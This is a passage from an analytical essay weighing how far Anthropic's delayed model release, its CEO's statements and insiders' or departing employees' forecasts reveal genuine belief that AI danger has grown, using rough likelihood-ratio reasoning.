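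Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because some investors may have been buying on weekend rumors that the company had found a way to break encryption. Amodei also had to decide before he could see how the market would react.

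There are better reasons to think that Anthropic gave up less by delaying than it seems. It announced the delay only after it had the $81 billion from its share sale. The delay may also have helped it keep worried staff, since several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company and Nolan describes more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day the shares began trading. In Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. If the theory is right, the benefit to recruiting offsets part of what Anthropic gives up with each responsible practice.

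Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try 14 days. The difference is hardly evidence of either hypocrisy or sincerity, because someone who sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, and thought it would be dangerous to fall behind, would do the same thing as a hypocrite.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. That seems about right, and it suggests a likelihood ratio of perhaps 3 for the November measures, between the ratios for a statement that sacrifices little and one that sacrifices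 a lot. If the two announcements were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 6, but they share some motives, so the true figure is lower. An outsider who began at 50% could reasonably become about 80% confident that Amodei believes the danger has grown. A longer delay in January, with competitors gaining on Anthropic and the share price falling, would be much stronger evidence.

### What insiders know

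People in AI companies have different interests from everyone else, but they may also know more. They see models before the public does, and they see how quickly each one improves on the last.

Employees of AI companies gain if their company does well, and people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to apply for jobs there. An outsider can't easily tell how much of an employee's bold forecast comes from knowledge and how much from a financial stake or expectations held before joining.

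Discounting insiders too heavily is also a mistake, and Kokotajlo probably made it with Anthropic's staff in August.

People who leave AI companies are useful evidence because they give up the salary but keep much of what they knew. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quotes him as expecting AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, which is close to what Amodei had written the day before. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon's decision to resign in order to give his warning suggests that such warnings are not only marketing.

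Coxon's departure ended his salary, but selection could still explain his views because he too once chose to work at these companies. A company could better separate the causes by comparing forecasts from staff in different departments. Sales and finance staff have much the same stake in the company as its researchers but see less of the research. If the researchers expect far more from AI than their colleagues do, information probably explains part of the difference. If all the departments give the same answers, financial interest and selection become more likely explanations.
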